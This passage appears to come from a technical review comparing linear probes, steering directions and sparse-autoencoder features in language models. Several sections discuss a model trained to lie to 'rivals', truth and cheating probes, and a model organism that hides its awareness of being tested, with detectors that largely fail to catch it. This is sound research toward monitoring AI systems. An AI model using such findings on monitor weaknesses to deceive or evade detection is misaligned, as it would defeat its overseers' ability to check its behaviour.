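This follows because $\Sigma_W w$ is $\Delta\mu$ and $c$ is a single number, so the result points along the mean difference. In the example, with classes of equal size, the matrix with rows $(1.25, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$ turns $(1, -0.9)$ into $(0.44, 0)$. The mean difference describes how the class shows up in the activations, while a probe's weights also depend on the noise they have to filter out.

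Whether the mean difference steers better depends on what the later layers compute, which has to be tested by experiment. If they use only $x$, a push along the discriminant has 74% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference. But if they use $x - 0.9y$, the discriminant has about 1.35 times the effect.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. Earlier comparisons had set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between the two ends:

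$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the correction for covariance weakens and the direction approaches the mean difference. The added term is also needed because they estimated $\Sigma_W$ from fewer examples than the activation has dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse without it. They expressed $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$ as well as the mean difference itself.

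Any direction will change a model's output if the steering is strong enough, so they compared directions at the same level of side effects. They measured side effects by how much steering changed each model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that caused a fixed, small change in those predictions. For truthfulness, the effect was the increase in the margin by which the model favoured the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the shift from negative to positive words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

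Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at much larger values of $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

Repeating the experiment at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Each combination had a range of directions within one standard error of the best detector, and a corresponding range for steering. In 59 of the 60, the steering range lay at or beyond the detection range on the side of the mean difference. The order of the two ranges doesn't establish whether some intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference.

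A simple geometric model accounts for much of this. It assumes that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour. A direction's effect relative to that of $\Delta\mu$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by how much harder one can push along that direction before reaching the same side effect. For the probe direction, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, while the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predictions matched the shape of all six steering curves, with correlations from 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for Gemma throughout and for the intermediate sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen.

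The position of the best steering direction is much less stable. In the main experiment, the probes and the steering used different texts. The sentiment probe, for example, used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker ran a second version with matching texts. The table shows each steering effect relative to that of the mean difference, so 1 means an equal effect. They chose the best intermediate direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

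| Concept | Model | $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
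| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

An intermediate direction seemed to steer sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference with the original texts, but with matched texts this advantage nearly disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Gemma's large gain for truthfulness is mostly an artefact of the matching, since removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of its mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. In all six cases, the steering range was still closer to the mean difference than the detection range was.

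Sadeghi and Becker estimated and tested the truthfulness directions on the same question set. A larger margin also doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. They studied directions computed from a formula, and a logistic probe trained on few examples may find a different direction. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, the gap between the probe and the mean difference was clear only in Llama.

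Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another through a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The share kept was smaller for the mean differences in 11 of 12 cases. But the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, and nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance.

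### Dictionary features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe, a direction at layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing that direction from the residual stream changed only 18.1% of the model's answers.

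An SAE with 16,384 features let them ask which parts of the activation account for the probe's score and which for the model's answer. The probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w^\top d_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the input and $d_i$ is its direction. They ranked the features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which is how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which is how much a tiny change in the feature would shift that preference. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. This is far more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but the lists are still mostly different, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

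They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features from both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and random features changed 1%. A further comparison used 16 features in every group and averaged over five random seeds:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
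|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, using feature strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| In both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions did not simply break it. The size of the edit doesn't explain the differences either. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length, while removing the features in both rankings took away 5.7%. On held-out statements the order stayed the same but the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for features in both rankings and 8.5% for probe-only features.

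The 12% overlap is weaker evidence against the probe than it first appears. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute nothing to its score because it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took feature strength into account, removing the 16 features that did most to reproduce the probe's score changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction. Their experiment shows mainly that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to the features behind its effect. The gradient ranking did no better on its own, because it measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas the experiment removes the feature completely.

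The changed answers also don't amount to control over honesty. In one run of 800 statements, removing 16 of the features that appear in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These features apparently supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them biases the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

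The results come from one model and one layer, and the SAE rebuilt the activations imperfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. When Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen3-8B probe that detects cheating in code, the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing SAE features then changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones.

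The features a probe relies on can also depend on how it is trained. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. All of them reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data, but the 30 features with the largest weights varied. At the strongest setting, their overlap with the unregularised probe's top 30 was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

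### A truth probe that also fits compliance

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) traces the problem to the training labels. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth when an ally asks for it and give the opposite bit when a rival asks. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are identical in every example, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned.

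In conversations with rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will rank these conversations in exactly the wrong order for truth. For any probe, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the expected answer on these conversations must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations.

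Without the probes trained on both kinds of conversation, a researcher might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The true bit depends jointly on the expected answer and who is asking, much as a disc's colour in Othello depends on "mine" and the turn, so a linear probe given only those two could not recover the bit in both situations. The perfect score means that the model's activations also contain the true bit linearly.

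The perfect score does not show that the model uses the bit, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a leftover copy of it. The probes trained on both situations also had about twice as many examples. When Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had instructions to deceive rivals, the better truth detector had less influence. In rival conversations where the bit was 1, pushes along that detector's direction at layer 32 kept the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%, while pushes along the direction from ally conversations moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. The ally-trained probe may partly track the answer the model is about to give, which would explain the difference. But each push was the same in every conversation, so it may only have made one of the two answers more likely in general.

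### Errors that probes detect and steering does not correct

Liu studied errors that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical exam questions it usually gets right. The model answered each question ten times, and Liu labelled a long wrong answer as "overthinking" if at least 60% of the ten answers were correct. A probe could tell overthinking from other errors, and Liu hoped that steering along a related direction would correct it.

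On 1,273 test questions, none of 29 fixed steering settings, which varied the layer, strength, set of directions and position in the text, produced a reliable gain. Choosing the steering direction by the type of error that the model's activation most resembled changed accuracy by $-0.2$ percentage points (95% confidence interval $-2.8$ to $+2.4$). Steering along the direction for overthinking alone spoiled more answers than it corrected, and steering towards correct answers in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The steering itself was working, because it changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail, and the same code successfully steered refusals.

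The probe was not very accurate. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common type of error. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each type, was 62.3%, and it caught only 34% of overthinking errors. Liu also lists work by other teams with much better detectors, including a clinical triage model in which probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98 but four kinds of intervention failed to use that signal.

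The timing of the measurement may be part of the explanation. The probe read the activation at the last token of the finished answer. The same kind of probe reached 54.4%, barely above chance, at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The first probe was therefore detecting something that emerged while the model was reasoning, and the error had already happened by the time the signal was clear. The signal was still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Liu kept only the 60% of answers that a related probe for correctness rated most reliable, which raised accuracy on the test questions by 5.5 points.

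Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar gap in step-by-step reasoning. They inserted an error into one step of a model's written reasoning and had it continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. Probes on Gemma-2-9B could predict which it would do. But across 11,556 attempts, steering along a single probe direction did not reliably change the type of behaviour at any layer or strength they tested. Steering along a combination of eight directions changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model followed the error. The probes were also less accurate than Jia and Mu first thought. When they replaced their rule-based labels with labels from a language model, accuracy on the same activations fell from 99.9% to 75.0%.

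*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies what happens when a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user then objects. Sometimes the model gives up its correct answer, which the paper calls capitulation. Aamir and Bin Adil found a direction for capitulation by taking the difference between the average activations before capitulating and before holding firm, comparing answers to the same question. They then removed this direction at every layer in three models and counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

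| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches after removal (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | $-2.1$ | $-5.9$ to $+2.1$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | $+1.4$ | $-2.0$ to $+4.8$ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | $-4.8$ | $-8.3$ to $-1.2$ |

Removal had a clear effect only for the most accurate direction, reducing switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction separates the two outcomes predicts whether removing it matters, and that doing better than random labels is not enough. Three directions, each from a different model, are weak evidence for this. The models also differ in size and family, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. A fourth direction, in Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil did not test removing it. Covariance cannot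 explain the two null results, because all three directions were already mean differences.

### What a failed steering experiment leaves open

A model may still use information that a probe can read even if steering along a related direction does nothing useful. A steering experiment tests one kind of edit, at particular layers and strengths, and another edit may succeed. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's moves only when they edited enough layers. In the medical questions, 29 fixed settings had achieved nothing, but a small neural network that Liu trained to edit the activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 others wrong.

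Removing a direction can also give a different result from adding it. When Liu projected out the overthinking direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model evidently needs something along the overthinking direction. Liu suggests that the overthinking signal shares its direction with the computation that answers the question, so a push meant to fix the error disturbs the rest of the reasoning. An equally good explanation is that correct reasoning depends on the direction itself. Either way, the failure to correct errors doesn't show that the direction has no effect.

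However, this reply cannot defend every claim that a model uses the information a probe finds. There is always another layer, strength or kind of edit to try, so a researcher who excuses each failure this way could never be proved wrong. Anyone who claims that the model uses the information should have to find an edit that changes the output as predicted. Until then, the probe is evidence only that the information can be decoded.

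Successful steering also needs a comparison with random directions, because some answers are easy to change by steering in any direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards saying "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the rate of that response by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

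## Sparse autoencoder features against linear probes in detection tasks

The truthfulness experiments showed that a linear probe can be an excellent detector even when its direction is a poor choice for steering. Dictionary features therefore face their strongest competition in detection tasks. Many researchers still expected SAE features to beat probes on inputs that differ from the detector's training examples.

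### Why a few features might carry over better

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on a few thousand labelled examples to detect harmful requests. In a model such as Gemma-2-9B, the probe fits a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the activation, so it can exploit any difference between the two classes, including accidents of data collection. If all the harmful examples are commands and some of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may learn to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. The same cue works on held-out examples from the same collection, so the researcher won't notice the problem until the probe fails on data from another source.

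An SAE might avoid this. If its features match the concepts the model uses, then violence, fraud and question marks will each have their own feature. A classifier limited to a few features should use the ones most closely tied to harm and leave out weak, accidental cues. It also has few weights to fit, which should help when labels are scarce or partly wrong.

To build an SAE probe, the researcher runs the labelled examples through the model and the SAE, which gives the strength $z_i$ of every feature $i$ on each example. The next step is to select the $k$ features whose average strength differs most between the classes:

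$$\mathcal{I} = \{\text{the } k \text{ features with the largest } |m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}|\},$$

where $m_i^{+}$ is the average of $z_i$ over the training examples that have the property and $m_i^{-}$ is its average over those that don't. The researcher then fits a logistic regression on these $k$ numbers and ignores the rest of the dictionary. With $k = 1$, the probe tests whether a single feature captures the concept.

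### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million.

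Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score overstates their value. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared toolkits rather than single methods. The basic toolkit contained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The extended toolkit added SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method from each toolkit with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. SAE probes add value only if the extended toolkit scores higher on the test data.

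With plenty of data and balanced classes, choosing probes by validation score meant using an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected because an SAE can add little when the dataset is large and clean. The study then made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes |
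| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkits with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Shifted inputs | Test texts altered, for example by translation, in 8 datasets | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any training-set size, class balance or noise level. On the shifted inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Validation scores selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, so the lack of gain was not simply because they were never chosen. The study used layer 20 because the baselines worked best there, which may have helped the baselines a little.

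### Early gains that stronger baselines removed

The same researchers had been more hopeful in a preliminary write-up on about 60 datasets, where they found probes on SAE features competitive with ordinary probes. They were most enthusiastic about using the features to find faults in datasets. Most of these advantages disappeared when they put the same effort into the baselines.

The clearest example concerns information spread over several tokens. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random subset of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still saw only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw activation entry is no remedy,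 because single entries have no particular meaning. A better baseline learns which tokens matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a = \operatorname{softmax}(x_1 \cdot q,\; x_2 \cdot q,\; \ldots),$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors. With this probe available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label were indeed ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On these mislabelled sentences, the SAE feature did considerably better than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate against the corrected labels over all sentences, so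 the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

In another dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One feature had an AUROC of 0.82 because it was active mostly on full stops, and the machine-written texts more often ended with one. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, where the probe was most active on punctuation.

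### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a narrower and more demanding test. The detector had to recognise when a user of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals, to some of the harmful prompts. They also disguised harmless tasks as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contains. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

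A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and held-out data of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on held-out data of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The SAEs had been trained on pretraining text rather than real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

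The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the dataset, a question-mark feature was among the best at separating the classes, because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training any detector, so the linear probe's score of 0.999 depends partly on data cleaning guided by SAE features.

In the same update, the team announced that it would give lower priority to fundamental SAE research. The harmful-intent result alone would not have persuaded them. They also cited other teams' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and said there were few convincing cases of SAEs beating good baselines. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and said they did not consider them useless.

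### Where the information goes

A linear probe's score can be split into the part that an SAE probe can see and the parts that it can't. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $e = h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error, then, apart from a constant,

$$w \cdot h = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot e .$$

An SAE probe can use only the features in the first sum, though it can weight them freely. The second sum contains the features that the selection left out, and the last term contains what the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

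To measure the effect of reconstruction error, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on $\hat h$, the activation rebuilt from all the features. On familiar data, the AUROC of these probes was at most 0.0024 lower than that of probes on the original activations. On the new data it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with those that had further training on chat. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that hardly affected performance on familiar data but helped the probes generalise. This test doesn't show whether the dictionary lacks a feature or has one with an inaccurate direction.

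Feature splitting spreads a concept across several features. A large dictionary may contain separate features for violence, fraud and poison but no general feature for harm, so a probe that uses only one feature detects only one kind of harmful request.

Feature absorption can make a feature miss part of the concept it appears to represent. Suppose a model represents an ordinary harmful request as $u$ and a harmful request about poison as $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1. As with the combined squares in Othello, the sparsity penalty favours rebuilding $u + v$ with a single feature. The $u$ feature, which appears to mean "harmful request", is then inactive on every request about poison. If a share $q$ of harmful requests concern poison, and the $u$ feature is inactive on harmless ones, its AUROC is $1 - q/2$, or 0.85 when $q$ is 0.3. A linear probe along $u$ gives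 both kinds of harmful request the same score and misses neither.

Both problems should shrink as the probe uses more features, which fits the good scores of the 20-feature probes on familiar data. The two problems can also explain the failure on new data. If the training set contains no poison requests, the selection rule has no basis for picking the poison feature, while a linear probe along the shared direction would still work. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example of this kind, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was less active in all 15 other languages they tested and completely inactive in French.

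A third possibility is that the SAE probe picks features for accidental cues, since the dictionary may represent those cues as well as it represents the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks with shifted inputs. They had one language model describe each of eight selected features and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then dropped the least relevant features. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. These gains are far smaller than the drop the shift caused, so accidental cues were not the main problem.

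The concept may also not be a combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent depends partly on what the people labelling the data consider harmful, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to describe it. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, probes with more features scored better, and so did probes on SAEs that allow more active features per token. This fits the explanation, but feature splitting would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs to know the true features, as in Othello, where the best SAE recovered most of the board but still less than a linear probe did.

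Better SAE designs might solve some of these problems, but there is little evidence of this so far. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probe scores that was not statistically significant.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. Each SAE also had 3,200 features and used 20 at a time. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average. They measured recovery by how closely the nearest SAE feature matched the direction of each true feature.

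In the more realistic version, some true features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, which allows exactly $k$ active features on each input, recovered 43%. In a version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK's result shows that this simpler task was solvable, so the failures came from the SAEs.

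Feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much from so few correct features. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' activation probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learns only the common features can reconstruct most activations well and still lack the rare ones, which may be the ones needed to detect rare misbehaviour.

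Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores can reveal such failures in a real model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one variant, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with restricted directions |
|---|---|---|
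| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions are less random than they seem. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to it. Two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still change the directions substantially. The stricter variants are more informative. With completely fixed random encoder directions, the explained variance fell to 0.60, but the best single feature still detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so one good feature is weak evidence that the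 SAE has found the model's own concept.

### Labels, and what to do when they are scarce

Defenders of SAEs point out that a linear probe learns from labels, while an SAE learns its dictionary without them. This difference explains why probes do better on familiar data, but it is a weaker defence on new data, where learning without labels was supposed to be an advantage. An SAE probe also uses labels to select and weight its features.

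Anyone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have only a few confirmed cases to use as training examples. SAEs seem well suited to this problem, but training a linear probe with extra negative examples may be simpler. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or as many as were available. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam detection and by 0.055 on a test of honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

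Kantamneni and colleagues varied training set size and class balance separately, so their scarce-data condition did not include the many extra negatives. Adding negatives has limits, though. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. Spam is also a much simpler concept than deception.

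### Discovery and steering

Another defence is that SAEs are for discovering what a model represents, which detection tasks don't test. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* doubted that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature, would do well on such tasks. Such an SAE would still be very useful for finding circuits when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

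The detection studies offer some support for using SAE features to find flaws. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark problem through SAE features and were not sure they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a probe can reveal such flaws too, but it gives only one direction, while an SAE can list several independent cues. Existing tools for browsing SAE features also made the search much quicker. Still, a feature's label is only a hypothesis. The feature that best detected texts about Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

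Steering is a separate use, and the evidence there is also mixed. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, has a model answer ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

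$$\frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{fluency}}},$$

so a rating of zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that simple baselines outperform SAEs, and that simply asking the model to include the concept works best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the SAEs did badly because of how researchers had chosen and labelled their features. Instead of using the usual automatic descriptions, they took Stack Exchange posts, which users tag by topic, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They kept the 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. It still did worse than prompting.

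Part of this gain probably comes from easier concepts. Keeping only the best pairs limits the test to topics for which the SAE has a good feature, but a user may want to steer towards any topic. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that on the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting had mostly closed, which easier concepts don't fully explain. Their method also needs labelled data, so it gives up the main advantage of unsupervised learning.

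### What a feature's detection score predicts

Jørgensen and Hansen found it surprising that features chosen for detecting a topic also steered towards it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that detecting a topic doesn't guarantee steering towards it. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first entry finds a slope of 1, but editing the first entry changes nothing. Natural text can't reveal this, because the two entries never differ in it. The same problem affects correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights.

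To predict the effect of an edit, Guo and colleagues multiply the change in each entry by the model's gradient for that entry and add up the results. They compared this with a linear probe's prediction on four model-SAE pairs. When they removed single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which they counted as wrong. It read only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

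This result seems to conflict with the truth-probe experiment in Gemma-2-9B, where removing the features with the highest gradients changed few answers. That experiment ranked features by the effect of a tiny change, regardless of how active each feature was. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the feature's activation, which is the amount lost when the feature is removed. Their predictions remained accurate when steering was about as strong as a feature's highest natural activation, but mostly failed at five times that strength.

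### A planted behaviour that detectors miss

Most detection studies rely on labels for the text, such as "harmful" or "spam", but the text doesn't supply a label for some properties of a model. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it, and asking it would change the situation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label for this by training Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, while leaving such thoughts out of its written reasoning. They call it a model organism because they gave it a known behaviour for study.

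The sign follows what the model believes fairly well. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when the instructions said that this was an evaluation, and in none when they said that it was not. Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. They used linear probes and two newer methods. The Jacobian Lens converts an activation into scores for words by using the average effect of the later layers, and an activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. These are the AUROCs on four sets of prompts, with the best version of each method and a second linear probe, TH-16:

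| Method | User chats | Reasoning tests | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| TH-16 probe | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |

None of the methods was reliable, and the scores on the reasoning tests are suspect because a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt's format. In those tests, whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

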